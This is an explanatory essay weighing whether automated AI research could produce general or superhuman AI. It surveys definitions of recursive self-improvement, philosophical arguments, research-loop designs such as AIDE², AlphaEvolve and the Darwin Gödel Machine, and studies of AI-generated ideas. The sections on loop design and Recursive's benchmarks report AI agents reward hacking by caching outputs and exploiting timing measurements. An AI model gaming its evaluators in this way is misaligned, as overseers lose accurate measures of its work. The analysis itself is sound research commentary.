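# Could Automated Research Lead to General or Superhuman AI? How to Judge the Evidence

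## What the claim is and what would have to be true

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to develop better ones. The work consists of thinking up a change to how a model learns or runs, writing the code, running the experiment and deciding whether to keep the result. AI companies already give much of this work to their own models. Some people in the field expect that the process, repeated often enough and on enough computers, will produce machines that match humans at every kind of mental work and then far outdo them. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports a forecast that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made in November 2026. Patel expects AI as good as the best human AI researchers within a couple of months, and AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030 or earlier. Salvaggio grants that models have become much better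 at coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, but doubts that they are gaining the other abilities they would need to improve themselves. Most of the dispute is about how AI that excels at AI research would come to excel at everything else.

The unit of the process is the research loop, a repeated cycle of proposing an idea, carrying it out, testing it, keeping or dropping it, and using the result to choose the next idea. A home baker runs a research loop when she wonders whether more water would make a lighter loaf, bakes one that way, tastes it, keeps the change or returns to the old recipe, and then decides what to try next. The evaluator is whatever scores a candidate result, which here is the baker's sense of taste. *When AI builds itself* (2026), by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, describes a similar task that Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude,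 gives each new model. The model must make some code that trains a small AI model run faster, and the evaluator is a clock and a set of correctness checks.

The claim is distinctive only because a better AI model can do the next round of AI research, whereas a better loaf of bread doesn't help anyone bake the next one.

### What the terms mean

AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a system with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities, but definitions differ widely on how capable it must be. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) sets the threshold near the median human. OpenAI defines AGI economically, as systems that outperform humans "at most economically valuable work". *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026), which quotes OpenAI, prefers a stricter test, under which a system must reach the level of 99% of human experts across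 a wide range of non-physical tasks and be able to work alone for days or weeks. The choice of definition matters here because very few people can do AI research. A system at the median might contribute nothing to it, while one that passed the expert test would probably be good at it. Whether AGI comes before or after automated research therefore depends partly on the definition, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) traces much of the apparent disagreement about AGI dates to differing definitions.

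Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a system far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work, so superhuman skill in a few narrow domains does not count. *From AGI to ASI* places AGI and ASI on one continuum, with no exact line between them.

Recursive self-improvement is improvement that also makes a system better at producing its next improvement. Authors differ on how strong the effect has to be. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found at least three uses of the term. Some people, including Elon Musk and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, apply it whenever a model's abilities help to improve models. The researcher Nathan Lambert reserves it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Favaro and Clark mean fully autonomous development, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor.

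Someone who asks whether recursive self-improvement has begun can therefore get three different answers in the same year. If any feedback counts, it began long ago. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) notes that almost any technology in human history would qualify on the loosest definition. If growth has to be faster than exponential, the answer is probably not yet, according to a rough estimate in the same paper. If full autonomy is required, Favaro and Clark write that "We are not there yet". One author can also use the term in more than one sense. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026), a collection of dated definitions, quotes Clark distinguishing a "maximalist" version, in which an AI designs its successor, from a "prosaic" one, in which AI companies only become more productive at a compounding rate.

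The "self" in "self-improvement" can also mean different things. The forum post *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?* distinguishes an easy version, in which AIs replace human researchers and develop other, better AIs, from a hard version, in which an AI rebuilds its own workings and keeps its memories and goals. The progress that AI companies report is towards the easy version, since Claude, for example, helps to build the next Claude, which is a different model.

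Because of this confusion, Cunningham and colleagues avoid the term and ask about self-sustaining acceleration, which is AI progress that keeps speeding up through AI's own contribution, with no growth in human labour or computing hardware. This definition is stricter than it looks because it excludes steady exponential growth. A laboratory that doubled the efficiency of its algorithms every year forever would not meet it, since the doublings would have to come closer together. The definition is also looser than it looks, because it allows human researchers to keep contributing as long as their number doesn't grow.

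### Good's argument and its missing premise

The idea is much older than the systems that now automate research. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can. Good wrote that there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", and that "the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that man need ever make". He expected such a machine to be built before 2000.

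The philosopher Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, set out the argument premise by premise and found that it depends on an assumption Good never stated. This assumption, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, is that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. It could fail because intelligence has an upper limit, because more intelligent systems are not better designers, or because returns diminish. For example, a 10% gain in one generation might lead to a 5% gain in the next, then 2.5%, and so on. A machine could then keep improving itself forever without gaining more than about 21% in total.

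With other numbers, the same kind of series grows without limit. Chalmers quotes a 1996 version from Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer who later popularised the term "recursive self-improvement". In it, AIs doing research double the speed of their own computers after two years, then after one year, then six months, then three, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. As Chalmers says, physical limits would stop the doublings at some point, but perhaps only far beyond the human level. We can't tell by logic alone which series describes the real world.

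Thorstad (2022, *Against the singularity hypothesis*) argues that an intelligence explosion requires scientifically implausible assumptions about growth, and that Chalmers's defence does not make them plausible. Chalmers partly answers this kind of objection by arguing that the thesis need only hold for as many steps as it takes to reach superintelligence, perhaps a hundred. A critic then has to show that returns fall off before that point. Neither philosopher's argument can settle whether they do, because the answer depends on measured rates.

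Good left out two more things. He treated design as thinking, but a new way of training a model has to be tested by training one, which takes chips and time. Cunningham and colleagues make the more general point that even fully automated research need not lead to an explosion if ideas become harder to find or some necessary input runs short. Good also started with a machine that already beats everyone at everything. The present claim starts with systems that do some research tasks well, so its proponents have to explain where the rest of the ability comes from. Chalmers saw that the process could in principle start below human level, with any system able to produce a better one, though he did not think it obvious that such systems would exist.

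Eurisko, a program that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat conceived in 1976, invented and tested its own rules of thumb and used them to design fleets that won a national war-game tournament in 1981 and 1982. In *EURISKO* (1983), Lenat gave the program about 40% of the credit for the win and described its discoveries as loopholes in the game's rules. He also reported that its attempts to modify its own control code always ended in bugs.

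*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) proposes a program, the Gödel machine, that may rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that searches for proofs, but only after it has proved that the rewrite is useful. It must skip any improvement whose value it cannot prove with the time and memory it has. The system in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) tests its rewrites by experiment instead.

### Six steps

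For automated research to lead to general or superhuman AI, six things have to be true.

1. Generated ideas work when someone tries them. Ideation, the production of candidate ideas before any test, costs little, and a proposal can read well and still fail in the experiment. If nearly all of them fail, a system that has a thousand times more ideas mostly has a thousand times more failures to pay for.

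2. The loop can tell true results from false ones. It keeps whatever its evaluator scores highly, so a faulty evaluator lets errors in and later ideas build on them. A system may also learn to raise the score without achieving what the score was meant to measure, which researchers call reward hacking. Eurisko shows how much this depends on the purpose. Lenat wanted to win a tournament, and loopholes won it; a navy that wanted to learn about ship design would have got very little from the same fleets.

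3. AI can complete whole research projects. A project includes choosing the question, deciding what evidence would answer it, and noticing that an approach has failed. An agent, meaning an AI model that takes many actions in a row towards a goal, might do each separate task in a project well and still need a person for those decisions.

4. The results speed up AI development. An AI system could make fine discoveries in chemistry that do nothing for the next AI system. Work on AI itself can also disappoint, because the slow parts of a project set its pace. If coding takes half of the time and AI makes coding ten times faster, the whole project goes only about 1.8 times faster.

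5. The gains outrun rising difficulty and limits on computing power. Each advance in a field tends to need more research effort than the last, and AI experiments use chips that more intelligence does not immediately supply. A laboratory that becomes twice as fast once has had a useful jump. For the process to feed itself, each gain has to pay for the next one, which is the condition that economic models of the feedback try to state exactly.

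6. The ability that results is general. A loop improves what its evaluator measures. Chalmers separates the capacity that amplifies itself, which might be programming, from the capacities people care about, such as doing science or acting wisely, and argues that these explode only in so far as they rise along with it. Cunningham and colleagues build the same distinction into their model, where AI can get better and better at improving algorithms while its value in the wider economy lags behind.

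The claim can fail at any one of these steps even if the others hold. If only the evaluator is bad, the result is a very productive laboratory whose findings are often wrong. A system that lacks only generality would be superb at code and mathematics but unremarkable elsewhere. Step 3 is a special case because AI may advance very fast even if that step fails. In one future that Favaro and Clark describe, AI does most of the work of AI development while people set directions and judge results, and efficiency still compounds. The claim about automated research would then be false as stated.

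Evidence for one step is therefore weak evidence for the whole claim. Suppose, for illustration, that someone gives each of the six steps an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold. The chance of all six is then about 26%, so a person can consistently think every step is likely and the conclusion unlikely. The chances have to be conditional because the steps are related. For example, a model good enough to finish whole projects probably also has ideas that work.

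### Four outcomes that are easy to run together

Full automation of AI research, self-sustaining acceleration, AGI and ASI are separate outcomes, and none of the first three guarantees the next.

Ajeya Cotra, whose scheme appears in Cunningham's collection, distinguishes degrees of full automation by what would happen if the humans or the AIs were removed. At "adequacy", AI could just barely keep a field going without humans. At "parity", removing the AIs would slow progress more than removing all the humans. At "supremacy", the work would go better without humans. A report that AI can run a laboratory by itself might mean any of these, and at adequacy the laboratory would be slower than before. Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish between being able to automate research and actually doing so, since regulation or slow adoption could keep people in their jobs after AI had matched them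 at equal cost.

A fully automated field can still slow down if problems get harder faster than the automated researchers get better. Research can also accelerate before it is fully automated, because a fixed number of people working with improving AI could be enough.

Human researchers with more chips could build AGI without automated research, and automated research could exist without AGI if its skill stayed narrow. ASI requires progress to continue well past the human level, but not to accelerate. Steady exponential growth would also reach ASI, though later, provided it didn't hit a ceiling first. Progress could also accelerate for a year or two, then stop short of both AGI and ASI once the easy improvements had been found.

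## How an automated research loop is built

The systems that people describe as self-improving AI do quite different jobs. One tunes the code that trains a small language model, another rewrites its own source code, and another speeds up calculations inside a data centre. Yet they all run much the same short program. The pseudonymous Chinese technology writer 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 (2026), in *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？*, compared several of them and found the same research loop in each. In pseudocode:

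```
store = [starting version and its score]
until the budget runs out:
    parent    = choose a past attempt from the store
    idea      = model proposes a change to the parent
    candidate = model writes the change into the parent's code
    score     = evaluator tests the candidate
    add the idea, candidate and score to the store
    if the score passes the selection rule:
        write the candidate back
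```

Writing a candidate back means putting it to use. The systems differ most in where they put it.

Autoresearch, which Andrej Karpathy released in early 2026, is about the simplest automated research loop that works. According to *autoresearch* (2026), a page of An Open Book on Recursive Self-improvement, the loop fits in three files. The agent may edit one of them, which holds the code for training a small language model on a single graphics chip (GPU). Each training run lasts five minutes. The evaluator is one number, validation bits per byte, which is the average number of bits the trained model needs to encode each byte of text it did not train on, so lower is better.

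Suppose the best version so far, called the parent, scores 0.950, where lower is better. The agent reads the file and proposes that the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights of the model being trained, start falling earlier in the run. It rewrites the few lines that control this and starts the training. If the result is 0.947, the agent keeps the edit and the next round starts from the new file. If the result is 0.952, it restores the old file and tries something else. Either way, the attempt takes about five minutes and no person has to look at it.

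Karpathy left the program running for two days. The agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that improved training, or about one for every 35 experiments, according to *Your AI Can Improve Itself*. Karpathy reported that the gains added up and also held outside the setting where the agent found them, according to the newsletter Latent Space.

### What designers choose at each step

A store that keeps everything is easy to build, but the model has to read it. The company Weco AI built AIDE², a system that rewrites research agents. Its starting agent put the full history of its attempts into nearly every prompt. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that these prompts grew for as long as the search ran. The final agent reads a short summary instead. Its prompts were about 50 times shorter on two of the test benchmarks, which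 left more of a fixed budget for experiments.

Summaries lose information, though. If a model rewrites its whole notebook every round, useful details are lost within a few rounds, so a system called ACE only adds entries and edits them locally. What the system records also matters. ASI-Evolve, another automated research system, has a component that turns each experiment's raw output into a report on what happened and why. According to gentic.news, when the developers removed this component, the system started well and then plateaued.

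A greedy search always uses the best attempt so far as the parent of the next one. This improves a good design quickly, but nearly every later attempt then descends from one early draft, and the search may use all its compute refining that design when a different one would have done better. The Darwin Gödel Machine instead keeps an archive of agent versions that run, including weak ones, because the descendants of a weak version sometimes outperform all the others. As a result, it runs many compute-heavy tests on lineages that never produce a strong agent.

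The final AIDE² agent uses a compromise called a bandit rule, after the slot machines in the classic version of the problem. It labels each line of attempts with one of five strategies, such as "conservative" or "aggressive rewrite", and usually picks the strategy with the highest value of

average score so far + √(2 ln N / n)

where N is the number of rounds so far and n is the number that went to that strategy. (This is the standard form of the rule, known as UCB1.) After 20 rounds, a strategy with ten tries gets a bonus of 0.77 and one with two tries gets 1.73, so a neglected strategy gets another chance unless its results have been much worse. Every five steps the agent also takes the best solution it has and continues it under a different strategy, which keeps the progress while changing the approach.

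Designers also choose whether to run one thread of experiments or many. Autoresearch runs one, so each candidate differs from its parent by a single change and it's easy to see which changes helped. The company Recursive runs many threads over long periods and merges the promising branches. This explores far more, but two changes that each help alone can cancel each other out when combined, so each merged version has to be tested.

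To generate proposals, a designer can buy many ideas from a cheap model or fewer from a strong one. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve does both, using the fast Gemini Flash for many ideas and the stronger Gemini Pro for deeper ones. The sensible choice depends on how much it costs to test an idea. When a test costs almost nothing, a designer can afford many bad ideas. Weco paid for a strong model to propose rewrites because testing each rewrite cost far more than proposing it. A designer can also improve the procedure that generates ideas. In *AEvo*, a second agent reads the record of past attempts and edits this procedure, which brought a 26% relative gain over the best competing evolutionary method.

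Implementation fails in an obvious way when the code crashes. When at least 15% of its attempts have bugs, the final AIDE² agent adds up to three recurring error messages to later prompts. Code that runs but doesn't correctly implement the idea is harder to notice. The store then records a good idea as a failure, and the loop may never come back to it.

Scoring usually costs the most, so it makes sense to run cheap tests before expensive ones. Autoresearch is an extreme case, using a five-minute run in place of training that might last months. But the cheap test may measure something else. A change that helps a model learn quickly in its first five minutes may do nothing, or do harm, over a long run. In *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, which covers 153 runs by 18 models on a similar speed contest, Prime Intellect expresses no strong conviction that methods found this way scale up. Cheap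 tests can also reject ideas that only help at large scale.

A fixed evaluator also limits progress, because an agent's improvement slows or stops once it has learned everything the evaluator can distinguish. The University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) describes this as an evaluation ceiling. But a system that may change its own evaluator can make the test easier. Recursive strengthens its checks as the search goes on. BestHub's *Recursive AI’s First Results* reports attempts at reward hacking on all three of the company's benchmarks. Some programs stored earlier outputs to avoid recomputing them, and others exploited the way the test measured time.

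The selection rule has to account for luck in the scores. If the scores contain normally distributed noise, the best of 100 worthless candidates will beat their average by about 2.5 standard deviations. A loop that keeps every apparent gain therefore collects changes that do nothing, but requiring a large gain discards small real ones. Repeating each test reduces the noise but uses up the budget. Keeping a lucky candidate does the most harm in a greedy loop, because all later candidates are built on it.

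### Where the result goes

Many loops solve problems outside the AI system itself. In 2025, an agent made by the Tokyo company Sakana AI came first in a programming contest with 804 human participants, using an algorithm it had derived by trial and error. That algorithm solves the contest's problem but doesn't make the model behind the agent any better at solving the next one. This kind of loop can therefore be extremely useful without improving the model that runs it.

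A loop can instead change the agent's own code, called its scaffold. The Darwin Gödel Machine picks a version of the agent from its archive and gives it its source code and a log of its failures. That version proposes a change and rewrites itself, and the evaluator tests the new version on coding tasks. Scores rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, another coding test. The agent's changes included more precise tools for editing files and a step that writes several solutions and compares them.

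These gains feed back because rewriting an agent is a coding task. The researchers tested this by keeping the agent that makes the changes fixed while the agents it worked on evolved. With that agent fixed, the SWE-bench score reached only 39%. So 19 of the 30 points came without recursion, and the other 11 seem to have depended on improving the agent that makes the changes. This is some of the most direct evidence that such feedback adds something. But it covers one narrow skill, and the underlying language model stayed the same, so the loop could only make better use of abilities the model already had.

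Some loops alter the model itself by changing its training data and weights. R-Zero uses two copies of one model, a challenger that writes problems and a solver that answers them. The challenger earns the highest reward when the solver is right about half the time, which keeps the problems at the edge of the solver's ability. A small model gained 6.49 points on mathematics tests this way. After a few rounds, though, the generated answers that the system treated as correct got worse, and performance fell. SEAL, a system from MIT, has a model write its own study material from a new text and then trains the model on it. Accuracy on questions about the text rose from 32.7% to 47.0% after two rounds of reinforcement learning. But each candidate set of study material requires a training run and a complete test, and repeated changes to the weights can damage the model's earlier knowledge.

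AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, is an automated loop that can change the infrastructure used to train models. Gemini models propose algorithms, automatic tests score them, and an evolutionary search keeps the better ones. According to Huxiu's *当AI开始自己造自己* (2026), Google DeepMind has used it on data-centre scheduling, chip design and AI training. AlphaEvolve made one kernel (a small program that performs one operation on a chip) 23% faster. The kernel performs a matrix multiplication used in training Gemini, and the speedup cut Gemini's total training time by about 1%.

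The large gain shrank because the kernel was a small part of the work. Code that runs 1.23 times as fast takes 19% less time, so if total training time fell by 1%, the kernel must have taken up about 5% of it. Even an infinitely fast kernel would have saved no more than that 5%. Gemini did help shorten its own training, which is real feedback. But shorter training doesn't make Gemini better at designing kernels unless Google uses the saved time for more training, and 1% more training would probably change very little.

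Recursive's system has the same kind of target. Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (June 2026) reports records on three benchmarks. One was Karpathy's five-minute training task, on which several dozen people and hundreds of their agents had already worked together. Recursive removed minor reward hacks from that group's best solution, ran it with ten random seeds and got an average of 0.9372 bits per byte. Its own system reached 0.9109. In a contest to train a small model to a set standard as fast as possible, it cut the record from 79.7 to 77.5 seconds. On 235 GPU kernels, it raised the average score from 0.699 to 0.754, where 1.0 is the theoretical optimum.

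The company also started its system from a deliberately plain training program that scored 1.059 bits per byte, and the system lowered that to 0.9344, slightly better than the group's best. Recursive cautions that the underlying models may already have known many of the techniques, so the system may not have rediscovered years of human work from nothing. All three benchmarks score small models and kernels, so a record on them doesn't improve the system that found it until someone uses the discovery to build a better one. The same is true of autoresearch, where the model that proposes the changes is not the small model being trained.

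*From AGI to ASI* adds another route, in which many AI systems improve collectively by dividing the work and specialising. Their organisation changes, but no single agent has to get better.

### AIDE² and its eight days

Weco's AIDE², which Noqta dates to 14 July 2026, puts one research loop inside another. In the inner loop, a research agent tries to improve code on a set of tasks. These cover machine learning, puzzle-like optimisation problems and the design of scaffolds. In the outer loop, a different agent rewrites the code of the inner one. To score each rewrite, the system runs the new inner agent on every task and averages the results:

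g(a) = (1/T) × (sum of agent a's private scores on the T tasks)

The inner agent sees only a public score for each task. A private score, based on data the agent never sees, determines whether the rewrite is kept. Every agent gets the same dollar budget for a given task, so a rewrite can't win by spending more.

The system ran unattended for eight days. The outer agent proposed 99 rewrites, and the loop kept seven, the last at step 85. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. A research agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749. Two further runs kept two and four rewrites. On four outside benchmarks not used in the selection, the final agent matched or beat the engineers' agent. One of these involved a weather-forecasting model, a kind of problem the selection tasks did not include. However, the version from step 47 did better than the final one on the weather task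 and on one of the other three.

Reward hacking also fell, although the selection rule did not require it. On a separate set of GPU kernel tasks, the starting agent reward hacked in 55% of cases and the final agent in 32%, compared with 39% for the engineers' agent. One task's scoring script crashed on all its test cases if a single case failed, and the rewritten agent included a patch that fixed this.

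The comparison between eight days and two years overstates what the loop achieved, though, because the result depended partly on those two years of human work. The engineers' agent served as the outer agent, which wrote the rewrites, and it ran on Claude Opus 4.7, a stronger model than the inner agent had. The starting agent was also a simplified version of an earlier Weco product. Given a good human-made improver and a clear measure of success, AIDE² found a design in eight days that was at least as good as the improver's own.

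Srikanth and colleagues call this recursive self-improvement because each accepted rewrite becomes the agent that the next round edits. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) applies a stricter standard, rejecting the label for an earlier system because one agent did the tasks and a separate one made the improvements. The main AIDE² run has the same structure, so it does not meet that standard. Weco also tested an improved agent in charge of the outer loop, but the result was inconclusive, so AIDE² did not show that the improved agent is better at making improvements. Weco claims Level 1 on its own scale, which means that self-improvement yields more than human development. Level 2 means that the improved agent is also better at making improvements, and Level 3 means that progress keeps accelerating on the same budget.

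At least one part of the final agent, a rule meant to stop it from choosing a lucky high score, never changed a choice when the researchers replayed it on the outside benchmarks. They cannot say which of the other parts produced the gains. Oddly, the outer loop always edits the best agent so far, a greedy rule that the best agent it produced no longer uses.

### Placing the systems

It helps to ask of each system whether a success changes whatever makes the next proposal.

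| System | What the loop changes | Does a success change the proposer? |
|---|---|---|
| Autoresearch | Training code for a small model | No |
| Recursive's system | Training code for small models; GPU kernels | Not on these benchmarks |
| AlphaEvolve | Algorithms, including part of Gemini's training | Slightly: later Gemini models cost less to train |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's own scaffold | Yes, but the model stays the same |
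| AIDE² | The scaffold of a research agent | Not in the main run |

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers and classifies their methods by what the system improves and who validates the improvement. The system may improve its behaviour in use, its weights through training, its evaluator, or the research process itself. A person may review every change, an automatic signal may do the scoring while people audit the outcomes, or the system may validate and apply its changes with no human review.

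The Darwin Gödel Machine belongs in the column for behaviour in use, because Chen and colleagues count changes to an agent's scaffold there. AlphaEvolve belongs under research. Their place on the other axis is less clear. AIDE², for example, worked through 99 proposed rewrites and applied seven of them without human supervision, but people had chosen the tasks, set the private scores and examined the final agent afterwards. The loop was closed within a single round but not across the whole project. Chen and colleagues find nearly all the work in the middle row, where people still audit the results. They find almost no systems that rewrite their own definition of "better" with no human review, the cell they consider most consequential.

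Chen and colleagues' main distinction is between bounded self-refinement, which improves a system against a fixed outside evaluator and tends to level off, and open-ended recursive self-improvement, which also changes the criteria or mechanisms of improvement. They also rank evaluators by reliability, from proof checkers at the top to a model's assessment of its own work at the bottom, and observe that demonstrated self-improvement is stronger where the evaluator is more reliable.

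In September 2026, thirty-five Chinese researchers, some of them at ByteDance and Tsinghua University, proposed five levels of AI self-improvement. According to The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026), AI at Level 1 carries out upgrades that people designed, and at Level 2 it finds its own weak spots and chooses how to fix them. By Levels 3 and 4 it also chooses what to learn next and how to adjust after release. At Level 5 it can redesign the improvement process itself. The researchers placed 75.4% of the 491 papers they classified at Levels 1 and 2, and 5.9%, or about 29 papers, at Level 5.

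The ladder measures who controls the process, not how well it works, so the twenty-nine papers at the top level are less alarming than they may sound. A system could reach Level 5 and improve very slowly, or even get worse. The Darwin Gödel Machine reads its own failure logs and decides what to fix, which is Level 2, but there is a case for Level 5 because the code it rewrites also does the rewriting, although its archive and benchmarks stay fixed. It gained 30 points on a coding test, and that gain is the same whichever level it is given. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a separate survey with the same main title as Chen's, conclude that some systems have improved how they produce later updates in limited settings, but that existing studies do not establish that self-improvement reliably accelerates.

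## Testing whether generated ideas work when tried

Each of these loops begins with an idea, and most ideas fail. In Karpathy's two-day run, 680 of the 700 changes did not improve training. That failure rate was workable because each test took five minutes on one chip. If a test takes weeks, the loop needs ideas that work much more often, or some way to pick out the good ones in advance.

In an August 2023 interview, *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, Dwarkesh Patel asked why language models seemed to have no good ideas. They had memorised nearly everything people have written down, he said, but had not made one new connection that led to a discovery. Patel thought a moderately intelligent person who knew that much would notice that two things cause the same symptom and see a cure. Amodei said he had no real answer, but guessed that the models had the knowledge and were not quite skilled enough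 to put it together. In February 2025, the Marginal Revolution post *Dwarkesh's Question* relayed Patel's report that nobody had answered the question well.

In 2026, AI systems solved famous open problems in mathematics, which shows they can have ideas that lead to discoveries. The remaining questions are how often they have such ideas and how much effort it takes to identify them.

In *LLM Daydreaming*, the writer Gwern Branwen took up Patel's question and suggested that models, unlike people, can't learn from their own attempts, because their weights stay fixed after training, and think only when someone gives them a task. Branwen proposed a background loop that draws two concepts at random from a store. A generator model looks for a non-obvious link between them, and a critic model scores the result for novelty, coherence and usefulness. Good results go back into the store to be combined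 with other concepts. A store of 1,000 concepts has 499,500 pairs, and adding one concept creates 1,000 more, so the loop would not soon run out of pairs to try. Nearly all of them would yield nothing useful, though, and Branwen guesses that the search could cost up to 20 times as much as a model's ordinary work.

The proposal depends on the critic recognising good ideas, which Branwen assumes is easier than having them, just as laughing at a pun is easier than making one up. But a research idea, unlike a pun, is partly a prediction about an experiment that nobody has run, so it is harder to judge just by reading it.

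### Forty-three ideas carried out by researchers

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers for *The Ideation–Execution Gap* and gave each one an idea for a project on language models. Human experts had written 19 of the ideas, and an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had generated the other 24. Participants could name preferred topics, but ideas were assigned at random within those topics, and nobody told participants where an idea came from. They spent an average of 103 hours each running the experiments and writing a four-page paper. The papers and code were scored by 58 expert reviewers, who also did not know the source of the ideas. Reviewers in an earlier study had scored the same ideas as written proposals, so every idea has scores from before and after someone tried it.

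| Measure (1–10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The ideation–execution gap is the drop in an idea's rated quality after someone carries it out. Ratings of AI ideas fell by 1.0 to 2.0 points, while ratings of human ideas barely changed except on the overall score. The difference between the two drops is statistically significant on all four measures.

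The change in ranking is less certain. AI ideas scored higher than human ideas on every measure as proposals and lower on every measure as finished projects, but with only 43 projects the final difference could be due to chance. The difference is statistically significant on most measures if each of the 181 reviews counts as a separate data point, but this overstates the evidence because each project received four or five reviews. The human ideas did not do well either, since both groups averaged below 5 for effectiveness, the score for mixed results against existing methods.

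Reviewers of proposals had to guess whether the method would work, and some assumed it would. One wrote that an AI proposal would be exciting enough to publish "if the experiments show significant improvements". Reviewers of finished projects could look at the results, and one gave the AI idea "Empathetic Cascading Networks" a low score because it did not clearly beat a basic prompt asking for empathy. These reviewers also noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs, which the reviewers of proposals had almost entirely overlooked.

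This explains why scores fell but not why they fell further for the AI ideas, since the human proposals got the same benefit of the doubt. Perhaps the experts had tried similar things before and had some sense of what would work.

Another possibility is that the participants spoiled the AI ideas by changing them. They made about three changes per project in both groups, all to details of the experiments such as the dataset or sample size. But for six AI ideas, they replaced the planned human evaluation with automatic scoring. One, "Sociolinguistic Role-Play Prompting", called for native speakers and cultural experts to rate a model's answers, which was a major reason the first reviewers found it exciting. The participant used a language model instead to save time and money, and a reviewer then complained that nobody had checked the answers by hand. When Si and colleagues repeated the analysis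 without these six ideas, the AI ideas' scores fell slightly more on average.

Reviewers may also hold finished work to a stricter standard. That would lower the scores of both groups and probably explains much of the 0.63 points that human ideas lost overall, but AI ideas lost 1.98. People spent a little less time on the AI ideas, 94 hours compared with 113 for the human ones. But reviewers rated the code equally good in both groups and found the projects about equally faithful to the original ideas, so careless work is unlikely to explain much of the larger drop for AI ideas either.

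Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, and several generations of models have replaced it. All the ideas were also about ways of prompting a language model, which are cheap to test. So the size of the gap is weak evidence about the models of late 2026, or about ideas for training models. Repeating the study at the rates Si and colleagues paid would cost about $120,000 for the 4,400 hours of work and the reviews, before any computing, and the models might well be out of date by the time the results came in.

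### Picking ideas before testing them

The study also tested Branwen's assumption that critics can recognise a good idea on paper, using human experts as the critics. If they could, the ideas they liked best should have done best in the experiments. The correlation between overall scores before and after the experiments was −0.09 for AI ideas and 0.16 for human ones, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, so a laboratory using these reviewers to decide which ideas to try would have done about as well by choosing at random. For excitement about AI ideas, the correlation was −0.32, although with 24 ideas that could be chance.

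Language models also have trouble judging research ideas. In *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, Li and Chen (2026) took 26 early versions of research ideas and made two successors for each. One was a summary of what the original researchers went on to do, with the results removed. The other was a language model's rewrite, which nobody had tested. A newer model, reading only the text, preferred the researchers' version overall in 13 pairs and the rewrite in ten. In the other three, its answer depended on the order of the two texts. It favoured the researchers' versions on novelty, by 19 pairs to 3, but the rewrites on effectiveness, by 13 to 10.

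Letting the judge search the literature shrank the authors' lead on novelty to 13 against 9. Li and Chen explain that the search found work similar to the authors' specific claims, while some of the rewrites' claims were too general for any search to match, so the judge didn't challenge them. The test was small, and nobody knows whether the authors' versions were the better ideas, but it suggests that a model critic can reward vagueness, which would make it less reliable for filtering ideas.

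Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) made a much larger comparison with newer models in *IdeaTaste*. They gave six language models the literature of four research areas up to the end of 2025, collected more than 90,000 proposals, and compared them with the papers that researchers in the same areas published in 2026. The proposals often shared a problem or a motivation with a human paper but much less often shared a concrete method. In a blind review, experts marked the AI proposals down least for presentation and most for expected success.

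That comparison puts the models at a disadvantage because the ideas in published papers have usually held up in experiments, and the human ideas that failed are missing. Two of the six models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, are also among their makers' smaller and cheaper ones. Even so, the newer proposals have much the same weakness as those from 2024, which is that their methods are weaker than the writing suggests.

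### Feeding the results back

If neither people nor models can reliably pick good ideas by reading them, the alternative is to run them all. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this for two problems in AI development. One is to train a small model to a set level of accuracy as quickly as possible. This is a pre-training problem, and pre-training is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The other is to make a small model better at mathematics within a fixed time. This is a post-training problem, since post-training improves a model that already exists.

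In execution-guided search, a language model proposes a batch of 50 or 80 ideas in plain words. A model then writes each idea into the existing code, making ten attempts in parallel and correcting those that don't fit. A cluster of GPUs runs the experiments and returns a score for each idea. In the next round, half of the new ideas combine the strengths of earlier ones that beat the starting point. For the other half, the language model sees a random sample of past ideas and must propose something completely different. The share of combinations grows over ten rounds.

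On post-training, the best recipe reached 69.4% accuracy, compared with 48.0% for the starting code and 68.8% for the best student in a Stanford course that assigned the same task. On pre-training, the search cut training time from 35.9 to 19.7 minutes, still more than nine times the 2.1 minutes that human experts had already reached in a public competition. Si and colleagues did not test whether either recipe helps larger models or works on other data.

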